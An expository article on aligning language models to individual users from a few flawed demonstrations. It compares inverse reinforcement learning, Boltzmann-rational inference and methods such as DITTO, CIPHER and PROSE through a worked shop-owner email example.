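# Aligning AI to a user from a few demonstrations when the user makes mistakes

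## What a user's example can and cannot tell a learner

Few-shot personalization adapts an AI model to one person using a handful of that person's examples, typically fewer than ten. The model is usually a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers train such models to suit everyone, so the resulting style is not any particular person's. A user who wants emails in their own style can try to describe it in a prompt, but good prompts are tedious to find, as Shaikh, Lam and colleagues point out in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024). Giving the model a few old emails, or correcting a few of its drafts, is often easier. Each of these examples is called a demonstration, and the person who supplies it is the demonstrator.

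Demonstrators make mistakes. An email can contain a typo, reflect a wrong belief about the law, or deliberately mislead its recipient. Most methods still treat demonstrations as the best possible behaviour. DITTO, the method of Shaikh and colleagues, explicitly assumes that the demonstrator does as well as possible by the user's own standards.

Suppose a shop owner wants an AI assistant to answer customers who ask about returns, and gives it four replies from the shop's outbox as examples. The replies are friendly, explain how to pack the item and where to send it, and promise a refund once the parcel arrives. The shop gives refunds only within 30 days of purchase, but none of the replies mentions this. When a fifth customer writes in, the assistant's reply will either include the deadline or leave it out.

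### Copying the replies, or working out what they were for

When small children watch an adult do something, they sometimes copy the exact movements and sometimes aim for the same result in their own way. Research reviewed in *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn* indicates that infants tend to aim for the result when the adult's success looked accidental ("Whoops") rather than intended ("There"). An assistant learning from four old emails has the same two options, but the emails include no such cue about what the user intended.

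A learner that copies a user learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action or output in each situation. A language model is already a policy, because it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible reply y to a prompt x. Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to copy, makes the demonstrated replies more probable. A perfect copy of the shop owner would leave out the deadline for this customer and every later one, whatever the owner's reason was.

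The alternative is to infer a reward function, r(x,y), which scores outcomes or outputs by how well they match what the demonstrator wants. It represents the fact that some replies would please the owner more than others, whether or not the owner thinks in scores. Polite replies and correct packing instructions presumably score higher. Mentioning the deadline may raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the assistant needs to know which. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well.

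To infer what a person wants from what they do, a learner needs an assumption about how wants turn into actions. Researchers call this assumption the behavioural model. If we write it as f, a person with reward function r follows the policy π = f(r). The learner observes some behaviour and looks for an r that f would turn into it. In the simplest model, the person always picks the highest-scoring option. In the popular "Boltzmann-rational" model, the person chooses at random, but the worse an option is, the less likely they are to pick it.

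What the learner can infer from the four replies depends on f, its model of how the owner's preferences produce behaviour. If the owner always picks the best reply, four omissions mean that mentioning the deadline scores no better than leaving it out. If f instead describes someone who overlooks deadlines, the same four replies are compatible with an owner who badly wants customers to know about them. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Practical behavioural models are much cruder, so they are always wrong to some degree.

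Even a correct f can leave the answer open. An owner who always picks the best reply might leave out the deadline because mentioning it scores worse, or because it makes no difference. This ambiguity has been part of the subject from the start. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour, and two years later Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to teach machines skills by example and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, are trying to achieve. They also found that any given behaviour is optimal under many reward functions, including one that gives zero reward for everything, since every policy is then equally good. To choose among these functions, they favoured those under which the observed behaviour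 beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

Ambiguity about the reward function matters less when the goal is to teach a skill. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, as judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This guarantee is useful when the expert performs well, but if the shop owner keeps forgetting something important, the algorithm is only guaranteed to get about the same result as the owner. Skalse and Abate make the general point that a learner can imitate a person despite having the wrong reward function, but needs the right one to understand them.

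Better prediction does not close this gap. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that even a perfectly accurate model of a person only gets as far as mimicry. To go beyond mimicry, IRL needs an explicit model of the person's mistakes, which determines which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) reach a similar view from behavioural science in *The Inversion Problem*. They describe a "smart" pantry that restocks according to what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos and has therefore always bought small bags. The pantry detects that the Doritos are gone and orders large bags, then more large bags, even though its predictions of what the owner will eat are excellent. Likewise, a hundred more of the shop owner's replies, if they came from the same habits, would make the assistant more certain that the owner omits the deadline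 but would not help it learn why.

### Why fewer than ten examples is a special regime

Training a language model normally takes far more data than one person can supply. Shaikh and colleagues say fine-tuning needs around 1,000 samples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs, takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Personalization is limited to what a user will provide. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) tests its method with one, two, four and eight examples per user. In *PRISP* (2026), which also assumes only a few relevant examples from each user, existing personalization methods got substantially worse with less than 1% of the usual training data.

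The number of demonstrations also affects how copying them compares with inferring a reward from them. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a small classifier to tell demonstrations from a model's own answers, then used the classifier's score as a reward. They measured how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's. With 4,000 demonstrations, copying alone won 79.0% of the decided comparisons and the inferred reward alone won 72.1%. With 500, the reward won 64.6% and copying won 57.9%, although the error ranges of those two figures overlap a little. Copying first and then applying the reward gave the highest win rate at both sizes.

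That is mild evidence in favour of inference when data are scarce, but 500 demonstrations are still far more than four, and another language model wrote them. This kind of inference also doesn't correct for mistakes. The reward measures resemblance to the demonstrations, so a flaw they all share becomes part of the target if the classifier can detect it. Here the classifier used eight features of each answer, including its length, its topics and ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, but not whether it stated a refund deadline.

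With four examples, a single bad one is a quarter of what the learner knows about the user, and the other three are too few to correct for it. The examples also cover few situations, so most of what the assistant does for the fifth customer must come from other sources, such as the model's original training or data from other users. Omissions are especially hard to interpret. The four replies leave out the deadline, but they also leave out the shop's opening hours and the name of the courier, and nothing in them shows that one omission matters more than the others. The assistant can single out the deadline only if it already has some idea of what customers need to know and what shopkeepers tend to want.

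More data would dilute a stray error and would eventually include a question that the first four customers did not ask. But it would not help with a mistake the owner makes every time, since a larger sample contains that mistake in the same proportion as a small one.

### Four sources of a flawed example

Correcting a user's mistakes requires a definition of "mistake". *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) gives a usable one, defining a mistake as the difference between the choice a person makes and the choice the same person would have made after careful thought, with a full grasp of the situation and all the information available at the time. This definition uses only the person's own standards. Economists who infer preferences directly from behaviour in effect assume the difference is zero.

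A slip is a random mistake. For example, the owner means to type the deadline but leaves it out because the phone rings. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that such errors happen in familiar tasks that people do without concentrating, and that training cannot eliminate them. A learner should give little weight to a reply that doesn't fit the rest and follow the others.

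A systematic bias recurs in the same direction, so averaging a user's examples does not remove it. Often the cause is a false belief, as when the owner wrongly thinks the deadline is printed on every receipt. The cause can also be a condition the data doesn't record. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift, but the algorithms that learn from radiologists' readings typically have no record of how long the radiologist had been working. The learner has to know about the bias from some other source or raise it with the user. *SIGMA* (2026) includes the second approach in an example "model spec", a written set of rules for a model's conduct. Under these rules, if a request rests on a factual error that changes the answer, the model should name the error and then serve what the user appears to need.

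When a mistake comes from a lack of skill, the demonstrator knows what a good result would be but cannot produce it. Perhaps the owner tried to write a sentence about the deadline, found that it always sounded unfriendly, and gave up. The assistant should then aim for the reply the owner was trying to write. That reply would be better than every example the assistant has, so copying the examples cannot produce it, almost by definition.

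A harmful preference is something the demonstrator wants that damages the demonstrator or other people. For example, the owner might leave the deadline out so that customers will miss it. Under the definition above, this is not a mistake for the learner to correct, because the owner could reflect for a week and still send the same email. The learner can infer the owner's reward function perfectly, but greater accuracy makes the outcome worse for customers. Knowing exactly what the owner wants doesn't determine whether the assistant should comply.

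A bias is not always this easy to tell from a harmful preference. The Doritos eater wants the crisps at eleven at night but, on reflection, would rather not have been offered them, so the large bags are an error by the eater's own standards. Someone who still wants large bags after thinking it over has a preference, possibly an unhealthy one.

A single act can come from any of these sources. *Reducing number entry errors* (Thimbleby and Cairns, 2010) describes a spreadsheet cell that contains "3.1." with a final full stop. Excel treats the entry as text and leaves it out of the total without a warning. The cell looks the same whether the user hit the key by accident, thought a final full stop was harmless, or wanted to falsify the accounts. Steinhardt and Evans, writing about IRL on the AI Alignment Forum, give the example of a person who takes a drug widely known not to work. The person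 might believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation leads to a different conclusion about what the person wants.

If the assistant takes a preference for a mistake, it overrides someone who knew what they were doing. Taking a mistake for a preference can be just as bad, as an example from Ludwig and colleagues shows. In New York City data, 47% of people who received a summons for a low-level offence failed to appear in court. The justice system assumed that they had chosen to stay away and threatened them with arrest warrants. When researchers redesigned the form to put the time and place near the top, failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points, about 15% of the original rate. So at least some of the people who seemed to be defying the court had not understood the form. The result does not show how many of the rest had chosen to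 stay away.

### Three readings of the four replies

The shop owner's replies admit at least three explanations.

The owner may want the deadline left out because customers who do not know about it will sometimes send things back on day 35, and the shop will keep their money. If so, the replies are competent, but the preference behind them is harmful.

The owner may want the emails to include the deadline but forget to add it. Four separate slips in a row would be somewhat unlikely, so a single lasting cause is more plausible, such as an old template that lacks the sentence or the false belief about the receipts. The owner would be annoyed to learn that the deadline had been missing.

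Or the owner may not care whether a reply includes the deadline, because late returns are rare and the matter has never come up. The owner may be indifferent or may not have formed a view yet, and a reward function does not separate these two conditions well. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that people often come to an AI system before they have worked out what they want, while alignment methods treat them as already knowing it and merely failing to express it. If they are right, this owner may have no preference for the assistant to discover, and a question from the assistant would help the owner form one.

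The right reply to the fifth customer depends on which owner the assistant is working for. If the owner forgot the deadline, the assistant should add it and preferably tell the owner about the gap. If the owner is indifferent, either version will do, and the customer's interest is a good reason to include the deadline. If the owner wants the deadline hidden, including it goes against the owner's wishes, and omitting it may cost the customer a refund. If a customer asked outright how long they had to return something, which none of the four did, the forgetful and indifferent owners would presumably answer "30 days", while the third would have a motive to avoid answering.

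## How current methods learn from a handful of examples, and what happens to a flawed one

Suppose the shop owner finds three more replies in the outbox, which makes seven. Six are friendly. In the other, a customer had asked for the returns address, and the owner, at the end of a long day, told them to try reading the website. The owner regretted it the next morning. None of the replies mentions the 30-day deadline. The examples therefore contain a slip that the other six replies contradict and an omission that all seven share.

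What happens to these two flaws depends on how the assistant learns. Some methods train the model on the examples. Others have a language model describe the preferences the examples seem to reflect. Still others fit an explicit scoring rule that distinguishes the user's replies from the model's.

### Training on the examples

Seven emails are very little data for ordinary fine-tuning, and a model can easily memorise them. DITTO gets more out of the same emails by turning them into comparisons. It assumes that no policy earns a higher average reward than the user's own, so the model's writing is, on average, at best as good as a demonstration. Shaikh and colleagues can therefore pair a demonstration with the model's own reply to the same prompt and label the demonstration as the winner, without anyone reading either.

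DITTO starts with a short round of fine-tuning on the demonstrations, which Shaikh and colleagues stop early to limit memorisation. The model then alternates between writing several new replies to each prompt and training on comparisons, which rank the demonstrations above all of the model's replies and newer replies above older ones. In each batch, 70% of the comparisons set a demonstration against a current reply, 20% set a demonstration against an older reply, and 10% set a newer reply against an older one. That last 10% makes sense only if the model improves from round to round, which Shaikh and colleagues usually observed but cannot guarantee.

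The training itself uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that adjusts a language model using pairs of better and worse replies. For a prompt x with winning reply y_w and losing reply y_l, the loss is

−log σ( α log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − α log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from just after the initial fine-tuning. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α controls how strongly training holds the model near the frozen copy. The loss falls when the model raises the winner's probability relative to the frozen copy, lowers the loser's, or does both.

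DITTO never fits a separate reward function, but it is still a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the connection. Take someone who wants a high reward but pays a price for departing from a default policy. The best such policy picks each reply with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/α). Solving this for the reward gives

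r(x,y) = α log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + V(x)

V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every reply to one customer and cancels out when DPO compares two of them. The trained model therefore has an implicit reward function, which gives a reply a high score if training made it more likely. This function can rank replies to the same customer, but not replies to different customers, because the comparisons don't determine V(x).

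Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 authors, ten from collections of students' emails and blog posts and ten from news articles, with seven training texts each. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and had the much larger GPT-4 judge which of two outputs sounded more like a real text by the author. DITTO won 77.1% of its comparisons with other methods on average, and it beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 12 percentage points. However, few-shot prompting, which pastes the examples into the prompt, did better than DITTO for three of the ten students.

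A study with 16 people also tested DITTO. Each person supplied four emails, then chose between outputs for two new tasks. DITTO had a win rate of 72.1%, compared with 60.1% for fine-tuning, 48.1% for GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt, and 44.2% for prompts that the participants wrote themselves. DITTO is still a standard baseline, used for example in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026).

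Most of the gain came from the first few demonstrations. Compared with a single demonstration, the win rate was 5% higher with two and 11.9% higher with three, but only 15.4% higher with all seven. One of the researchers labelled 500 pairs of outputs, and training on those pairs worked less well than training on four demonstrations. So each demonstration has a lot of influence, and presumably a flawed one does too. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that demonstration quality affects the result, but they did not measure this.

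Their benchmark would not have shown the damage in any case, because GPT-4 judged resemblance to the author, and a model that reproduced an author's habitual mistake would have scored higher for it. The 16 participants judged by their own preferences, which is closer to what matters, but a person who overlooked a fault while writing can overlook it again while judging. Shaikh and colleagues also cannot tell whether the model's values have shifted after several rounds or only its style.

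### Ten wins for a rude reply

In Shaikh and colleagues' main setup, the model writes ten replies to each prompt. With seven examples, there are 70 possible comparisons per round between a demonstration and a current reply. In ten of these, training treats the rude email as better than the model's reply to the same customer. Most of those ten replies are presumably polite, and the owner would rather have sent almost any of them. A full run has 40 updates with about 24 comparisons each. If the seven demonstrations appear equally often, training favors the rude one about 120 times.

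DITTO's assumption is about averages, so it does not justify those labels even if it is true. An owner who writes better than the model on average can still sometimes write something worse. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption does not guarantee the order of any particular pair, but say the approach works well in practice.

DPO only compares replies to the same prompt, and the six friendly replies answer other customers, so they cannot directly offset the rude one. They can affect the model's answer to this customer only through the network's weights, which all prompts share.

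DPO also pushes the rewards of two replies furthest apart when the labels always favour the same one. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives log(q/(1−q)) as the difference in implicit reward at which training would settle, where q is the probability that the label favours the first reply. If the owner would choose the rude reply over a typical polite one only one time in ten, the rude reply's reward should be about 2.2 lower. In DITTO's labels the rude reply always wins, so q is 1 and the difference is infinite. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reaches a matching result for the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update. The gradient shrinks as the model's implied preference approaches the labelled one and vanishes only when they are equal. With DITTO's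 labels they never become equal, so training ends only when the researchers stop it.

There are versions of DPO that allow for wrong labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one called robust DPO, which takes an assumed error rate ε and replaces the loss with

[ (1 − ε) · loss(y_w, y_l) − ε · loss(y_l, y_w) ] / (1 − 2ε)

This correction subtracts the share of the loss that flipped labels would contribute. Ten wrong labels in 70 is an error rate of about 14%, within the 5% to 20% that the guide gives as typical of human labelling. But the correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, and DITTO's ten errors all concern one customer. Nearly every label for that customer is wrong, so the rude reply still ranks highest after a correction for 14% errors.

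### Why a rare error may grow

A contrastive loss such as DPO teaches the model whatever separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones. It may therefore amplify an error in the user's demonstrations if the base model rarely makes that error. This argument rests on the mathematics, not on an experimental result.

As Wiliński and colleagues note, if the scoring function is flexible enough, pairwise training ends up ranking replies by the ratio of their probability among the demonstrations to their probability among the model's own samples. Suppose all seven customers sent the same question, and after the initial fine-tuning the model snaps at one customer in 1,000. Rudeness appears in one demonstration out of seven, about 143 times as often, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 5. Packing instructions appear in all seven demonstrations, but if the model already includes them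 in nine replies out of ten, the ratio is 1.1 and its logarithm is 0.1. By this measure, the rudeness the owner regrets is a far stronger signal than the packing instructions the owner always includes.

How rude the assistant becomes depends on α. According to the formula for the implicit reward, the ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by the ratio raised to the power 1/α, then rescales. With α = 1, the assistant copies the demonstrations and is rude in one reply out of seven. With α = 0.5, it is rude about 97% of the time. Shaikh and colleagues used 0.05. If the model had already been rude in one reply out of seven before the comparisons, it would have stayed at that rate for any value of α.

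That calculation assumes a fixed set of model samples and unlimited training. DITTO stops after 40 updates and keeps drawing fresh samples, which should limit the error. Once the assistant snaps at more than one customer in seven, rudeness becomes more common among the losers than among the winners, so training starts to discourage it. When Shaikh and colleagues drew all the samples at the start, the win rate on the students' texts fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. Exaggerated quirks may partly explain the drop, but they did not look into this.

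DPO also does not reliably make the winning reply more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that the probabilities of both replies can fall together, because lowering the losing reply's probability reduces the training loss so effectively. The assistant might therefore become less polite without learning the owner's particular rude sentence, and what it would write instead is hard to predict.

The missing deadline is different because its effect depends on whether the model tends to mention one. If the model does not know the shop's rules, it may rarely mention a deadline, so winning and losing replies both leave it out and the comparisons don't teach the model to add or omit it. But if the model tends to add a line about returning items within 30 days, that line appears only in losing replies. Training would then remove a sentence that the owner forgot to include but would have wanted.

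### Putting the preferences into words

Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and write down the user's preferences. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called CIPHER, for writing assistants whose drafts the user corrects. After each correction, CIPHER measures how much of the text changed. If the change is large enough, a language model writes a short description of the preference that best explains it, such as "bullet points, brief". CIPHER stores this description with a numerical representation of the document the user was working on. For the next task, it finds the most similar past documents (one or five in the tests), has the language model merge their descriptions if there are several, and adds the result to the prompt.

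Gao and colleagues assume that a hidden preference drives all the user's edits. They concede in a footnote that users may sometimes edit against their own preference, but their method, CIPHER, has no step for handling such edits.

In Gao and colleagues' main test, GPT-4 played the user for 200 rounds, following a preference that depended on the type of document. CIPHER cut the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, but its descriptions of the preferences were less accurate than these figures suggest. The researchers checked whether each description was closer to the right preference than to those for other types of document. For emails, it was in 36% to 49% of rounds, depending on the version of CIPHER, compared with 25% for guessing. The version that reduced email editing the most scored 36%. This measure is harsh because some of the preferences overlapped, but less editing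 is still weak evidence that an assistant has understood its user.

Suppose the assistant drafts a polite email and the tired owner replaces it with the rude one. The edit is large, so the language model explains it with something like "curt, refers customers to the website". CIPHER stores this description without comparing it with any other edit. If it retrieves only one past case, the next customer who asks for the returns address gets a curt reply that points to the website. If it retrieves five, the reply depends on how the language model combines "curt" with several friendlier descriptions. The mistake at least affects only similar emails, and the owner can read the description and delete the offending words, which nobody can do with DITTO's weights.

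When the owner leaves a draft unedited, CIPHER stores its current description of the owner's preferences again, as if it were correct. So if the owner doesn't notice that a draft lacks the deadline, CIPHER keeps the description that produced that draft.

Edits can also serve as training data. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) treats them as preferences, as texts to copy, and as a measure of how much the user had to change the original draft. The owner's bad-tempered edit would mislead a learner whichever way it was used.

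### Checking a preference against other examples

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz et al., 2025) adds the check that CIPHER lacks. Its method, PROSE, learns from texts that the user wrote without the assistant's help. A language model writes its own version of each text, compares it with the user's, revises its description of the user's preferences and tries again, up to five times. PROSE then splits the descriptions into parts, such as "use emojis" or "use alliterations". For each part, the language model rates how strongly each relevant earlier sample confirms it, from −2 to 2. PROSE deletes any part whose average rating falls below a threshold, which the researchers set between 0.25 and 0.75 depending on the model.

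Suppose the description includes "be dismissive", and PROSE checks that phrase against the rude reply and two friendly ones. The ratings are 2 for the rude reply and −2 for each friendly one, which average about −0.7, so PROSE correctly deletes the phrase. DITTO has no equivalent step.

The missing deadline would pass the same check, because every reply the owner wrote would be consistent with a description that included "do not mention return deadlines". A consistency check can catch a slip, but it tends to confirm a systematic bias. It can also delete real preferences that rarely come up. If the owner pays the postage only when goods arrive damaged, and one of seven emails concerns damaged goods, that email looks like a slip too. With only one example, there are no others to check it against.

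The check added little in the experiments. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave PROSE five samples from each of nine users simulated by GPT-4o. Removing the check lowered the accuracy of the descriptions by 1.5% and the quality of the writing by 1.7%. They found in the logs that most of the parts the check deleted were harmless, either because the model would have done the same without them ("be concise and direct") or because they fitted only one passage.

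The 1.7% is about what one would expect from users who make no mistakes. The simulated users worked from a fixed list of preferences, so their samples contained few false leads for the check to remove. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026), which reused the benchmark, describes its preferences as mainly stylistic. They include emojis, rhyme, archaic language and sarcasm. The 1.7% is therefore a poor guide to how much the check would help the shop owner.

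The simpler method of pasting the samples into the prompt worked better than PROSE's descriptions on average across four language models, although the two were about level with GPT-4o. Using both together worked best, but the prompt then contains the rude email even after PROSE has deleted the preference inferred from it.

Even then, the model might not copy the rudeness, since models do not pick up every kind of flaw from a sample. *Imitating Mistakes in a Learning Companion AI Agent for Online Peer Learning* (2025) reports that a model given a learner's essay, including its grammatical errors, had trouble writing a new essay at the same level.

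### Scoring replies on named features

Wiliński and colleagues used a method called PARED to compare copying with inference, with a classifier supplying the reward. People can read this reward function because the classifier uses only eight numbers per reply (two ratings, five topic shares and the length), their squares and the product of each pair. The reward for a reply is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that the reply is a demonstration. Reinforcement learning trains the model to produce replies with higher rewards, while the classifier is repeatedly refitted to the model's latest replies.

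In one experiment by Wiliński and colleagues, the model's win rate against the original was 85.8% when the classifier was refitted and 58.1% when it was fitted once and frozen. The frozen classifier had learned that longer replies were more likely to be demonstrations, so the model learned to write longer ones. Its average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the demonstrations averaged 532. With refitting, the average stayed near 648.

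This is the nearest thing to a test of the argument about rare errors, although length is not an error and PARED does not use DITTO's loss. Length distinguished the demonstrations from the model's early replies. When the replies used for comparison stayed fixed, the model's length grew far beyond that of the demonstrations, and fresh samples largely prevented this.

PARED would represent the rude reply only by its eight numbers. If the six friendly replies score 9 for helpfulness and the rude one scores 2, the average is 8. The classifier can no longer distinguish the model's replies from the demonstrations when they match on the averages of all the numbers, squares and products, so the slip lowers the target for average helpfulness from 9 to 8. The model could move towards that target by being slightly less helpful to everybody. The squares give some protection, because six nines and a two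 have an average square of 70, while seven eights have an average square of 64.

Wiliński and colleagues point out that PARED cannot recover behaviour that its features do not capture. The missing deadline could therefore influence the reward only through its slight effect on length, topics and the two ratings, which would partly protect the customer. But PARED also could not learn the omission if the owner had a good reason for it.

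PARED is also not a few-shot method as it stands. Eight features with their squares and pairwise products give 44 coefficients, which seven emails cannot determine. Wiliński and colleagues fitted their classifiers to groups, one for adult readers and one for children, so their results don't show how PARED would do with one person's sent emails.

### Tests without deliberate mistakes

None of the experiments on DITTO, CIPHER, PROSE or PARED included deliberately flawed examples. The students and journalists whose texts Shaikh and colleagues used for DITTO must have made some mistakes, but nobody marked them or checked whether the trained models repeated them. In the main tests of CIPHER and PROSE, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the users and followed their assigned preferences, apart from any mistakes of their own. The language models that wrote PARED's demonstrations were told to give good answers.

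Some researchers do add noise to what simulated users write. In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model edits the user's requests and feedback because real ones are often messy. It inserts typos, removes constraints and makes references vague, to an adjustable degree. An assistant that can handle a badly worded request has not necessarily learned to handle a bad example of the user's own work.

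A direct test would need few new tools. Researchers could insert a known error into one of the seven training texts for each author in Shaikh and colleagues' benchmark, then count how often the trained model repeats it on new prompts. They could also check whether DITTO exaggerates rare errors by running the test once with an error that the base model often makes and once with one that it almost never makes.

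## Random mistakes and how much a few examples can settle

DITTO, CIPHER, PROSE and PARED do not estimate how often the user slips. With such an estimate, a learner could treat the rude email as a bad moment from someone who usually writes politely. The usual way to supply one is the Boltzmann-rational model, which gives the probability that a person with reward function r answers prompt x with reply y:

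P(y|x) = exp(β · r(x,y)) / Σ exp(β · r(x,y′))

The sum runs over every reply y′ that the person could have sent. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. Suppose the shop owner can send only a polite reply or a rude one, and the polite reply is worth 1 more to them. They are then polite 88% of the time at β = 2 and 62% of the time at β = 0.5. Under this model, people make mistakes, but serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. For tasks with several steps, such as driving across a city, researchers replace the reward of a single option with the total reward that follows from it.

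### From noisy choices to a reward function

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers, who do not always drive perfectly. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns, and assumed that a route's reward is a weighted sum of these. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the drivers' average features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which favours particular routes only as much as matching the averages requires. This distribution is the Boltzmann formula applied to whole routes, and larger weights make it favour high-reward routes more strongly, as a larger β would. Training raises a feature's weight if the feature is more common in the drivers' routes than in the model's, lowers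 it if the feature is less common, and stops when the averages match.

The data came from 25 drivers and covered more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route matched the driver's actual route for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a model that always picked the fastest route. An older method reached 75%. It looks for a reward function that makes the observed routes clearly better than all others, but often no such function exists when drivers make mistakes.

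Matching the averages also reproduces the mistakes. If politeness is the only feature of the seven emails, the method gives it a weight of ln 6, or about 1.8, because that weight makes the model polite six times out of seven. An assistant that samples its replies from this model will snap at one customer in seven, as the owner did. To do better than the owner, it has to always send the reply that scores highest under the inferred weight.

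Maximum-entropy IRL returns a single set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave a probability to every candidate reward function, since a few observations usually fit several. Their method starts with a prior, the probability of each reward function before any demonstrations. It multiplies the prior by the Boltzmann probability of each observed choice, then rescales the results to add up to 1 to get the posterior. Multiplying assumes that the person pursues the same reward by the same rule throughout, so that each choice counts as separate evidence. In tests on simulated agents that planned too few steps ahead or had not quite finished learning, the method recovered the agents' rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's original algorithm.

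### How far one email moves the odds

Suppose a polite email is worth either 1 more to the shop owner than a rude one, or 1 less. A polite email is e^β times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, so seeing one multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 7.4 if β is 2, but only by 1.6 if β is 0.5. A rude email divides the odds by the same factor.

With four polite emails and one rude one, the rude one cancels out one of the polite ones and leaves odds of e^(3β), which is about 403 to 1 at β = 2 and 4.5 to 1 at β = 0.5. So after the same five emails, the learner can be almost certain or still unsure, depending on the value of β it had to assume.

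A third possibility is that the owner does not care about politeness and is polite or rude with equal probability. The table shows the posterior probability of each hypothesis given the seven emails, six polite and one rude, when all three hypotheses start out equally likely.

| Assumed β | Prefers polite replies | Does not care | Prefers rude replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 25% | 6% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | less than 0.01% |
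| 10 | 0.6% | 99.4% | practically 0% |

At β = 2, the model correctly attributes the rude email to chance, whereas DITTO rewards the assistant for imitating it. At β = 10 (the bottom row), an owner who prefers polite replies would write a rude one only about once in 22,000 emails, so a single rude email nearly rules out that preference. An owner with no preference could easily have written the same mix of polite and rude emails. A learner that overestimates how careful the owner is will therefore conclude that the owner has no preference about manners.

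### Four omissions in a row

The original four replies all leave out the 30-day deadline. Suppose again that the learner considers three equally likely hypotheses: the owner wants the deadline left out, does not care, or wants it included but sometimes omits it by random mistake. A reply that fits the owner's wishes is worth 1 more than one that does not, and β is 2.

An owner who wants the deadline out omits it with probability 0.88, so the probability of four omissions is 0.88⁴, or about 0.60. For an owner who does not care, it is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. An owner who wants the deadline in omits it with probability 0.12, so the probability of four omissions is 0.12⁴, or about 0.0002. Rescaling these three probabilities to sum to 1 gives posteriors of about 91% for "wants it out", 9% for "does not care" and 0.03% for "wants it in".

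If the owner has been using an old template, the learner becomes nearly certain that a repeated oversight is deliberate. The model treats the four omissions as separate accidents, although the template caused them all. More emails of the same kind make the error worse. After seven omissions, the learner assigns a 98% probability to the owner wanting the item left out.

A lower β makes the learner less confident but doesn't correct it. At β = 0.5, the posteriors are 64%, 27% and 9%. At β = 0, the emails provide no information, so each hypothesis keeps its prior of one third. Under this model, no value of β makes omitting the deadline evidence that the owner wants it included.

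The 91% also depends on treating the reply as a choice between two options. The Boltzmann formula assumes that the relative probability of two options does not depend on the other options available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves that only the Boltzmann formula satisfies this assumption and a few other conditions, but warns that the assumption fails when options are similar. Emails resemble each other a great deal. If the owner chooses among ten friendly replies, of which only one mentions the deadline, even an owner who does not care about the deadline will leave it out nine times out of ten, and the posteriors at β = 2 become 56%, 39% and 5%. This seems closer to common sense, since most emails leave out most things. But the posteriors then depend on how the learner lists the replies that the owner did not send.

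The assistant would leave out the deadline in all these versions. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner minimises its average loss by maximising the posterior mean of the reward. If including the deadline is worth −1, 0 and +1 under the three hypotheses, its mean value is −0.91 at β = 2 and −0.56 at β = 0.5, so leaving it out is better in both cases. The extra doubt matters only if the assistant can ask the owner, or if wrongly omitting the deadline is worse than wrongly including it.

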